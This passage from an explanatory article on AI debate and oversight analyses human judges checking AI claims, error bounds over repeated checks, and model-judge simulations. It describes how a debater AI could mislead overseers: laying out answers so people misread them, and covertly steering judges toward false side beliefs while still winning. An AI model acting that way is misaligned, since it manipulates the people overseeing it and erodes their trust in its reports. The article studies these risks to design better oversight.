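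Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well across a large domain. Dai replied that an AI that used Newton's laws to answer every physics question could be disastrous, especially with adversaries around. Irving answered that physicists began to see the limits of Newton's theory long before they had a replacement. An oversight scheme could likewise recognize the limits of its theories and decline any question beyond their tested range, even if the AI knew a better theory.

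Declining a question seems much safer than guessing, but developers would have to give up some of what the AI could do. Irving accepts that declining fails if the only way to succeed, say in competition with other AI systems, is to use the better theory. Somebody also has to recognise which questions to decline. Physicists can state the tested range of a theory in terms of energy and length. Nobody has a comparable measure for philosophical questions, so a debater might pass off a strange question as an ordinary one.

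### Checks that a person may carry out wrongly

Proofs can allow for human error more directly when a claim is definitely true or false and the judge can test parts of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person who checks one AI's claim over several rounds and rejects it after a single failed check. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most

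1 − c(1 − q)

A true claim passes with probability at least a × c, where a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The judge tests the result on a random column of zeros and ones instead of redoing the calculation. A wrong result fails this test at least half the time, so q is 50%. If a and c are both 99%, a false claim passes one round at most 50.5% of the time and a true one at least 98% of the time. Over several rounds, these limits multiply.

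| Checks passed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

If developers want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of checks that guarantees both. The paper reaches the same number with slightly different figures. It also considers a judge who multiplies the tables in full, which would catch any error if done correctly. With an assumed 6.2% chance that the judge makes a mistake, though, this check would miss the 5% target.

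The AI can't steer the judge towards a weak spot here, because it commits to its result before the judge picks the tests at random. But random tests are inefficient when a false claim contains a single small error. A conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If it breaks only one, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. With c at 90%, the judge would need 332 passed checks to get false acceptances below 5%, and a correct schedule might almost never pass that many. Going through the list once would take only 100 checks.

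For human judges, c is the hardest number to justify. It has to hold for every answer the AI might give, including an accurate answer laid out so that people misread it. An average success rate from an experiment doesn't show that it does. If a crafted layout lowered c from 99% to 50% in the tables example, a false claim could pass all five checks 24% of the time instead of 3.3%. Nobody has measured c for people doing these checks.

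Questions don't protect as well when the judge has no such checks. In the paper's simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the judge and questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 freely. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones without any change. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. The judge may have lacked the knowledge to test the harder answers, in which case more questions would not have helped much.

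### What a debater conveys besides the verdict

A scheme can produce the right verdict and still leave the judge with a false belief about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several ways to win with a correct answer and can choose between them for a hidden purpose. In their example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge would be right about the bridge but might also blame the maintenance crew, whose conduct was not part of the debate.

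In their mathematical model, such hints can build up over many rounds even if each is too slight for the opponent to challenge. The debater's chance of winning hardly changes, so a test based only on verdicts would miss the effect.

This could also weaken the other guarantees, which assume that the judges don't change. If judges carry a false belief from one debate into the next, their error rate may rise after developers have measured it. Buhl and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. Their plan includes a second copy of the AI that talks to developers, and they say this copy needs its own safety case, covering persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance.

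Holland and colleagues propose a consistency check in which the opponent can also object to a steady lean across many recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, so a lean in one direction becomes easier to detect. In the model, checking 100 rounds together reveals a lean one-tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. A debater whose lean is well above this threshold wins less than 1% of the time, while one who defends a true claim without leaning still wins at least 60% of the time.

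Longer stretches mean more work for the judge. The guarantee also covers only a consistent bias in numerical estimates, not a debater's influence on the judge through the choice or order of true facts. The model measures how much information the exchange contains about the hidden subject, not whether people notice or believe it. Experimenters would have to ask judges what else they came to believe, as well as check whether their verdicts were right.
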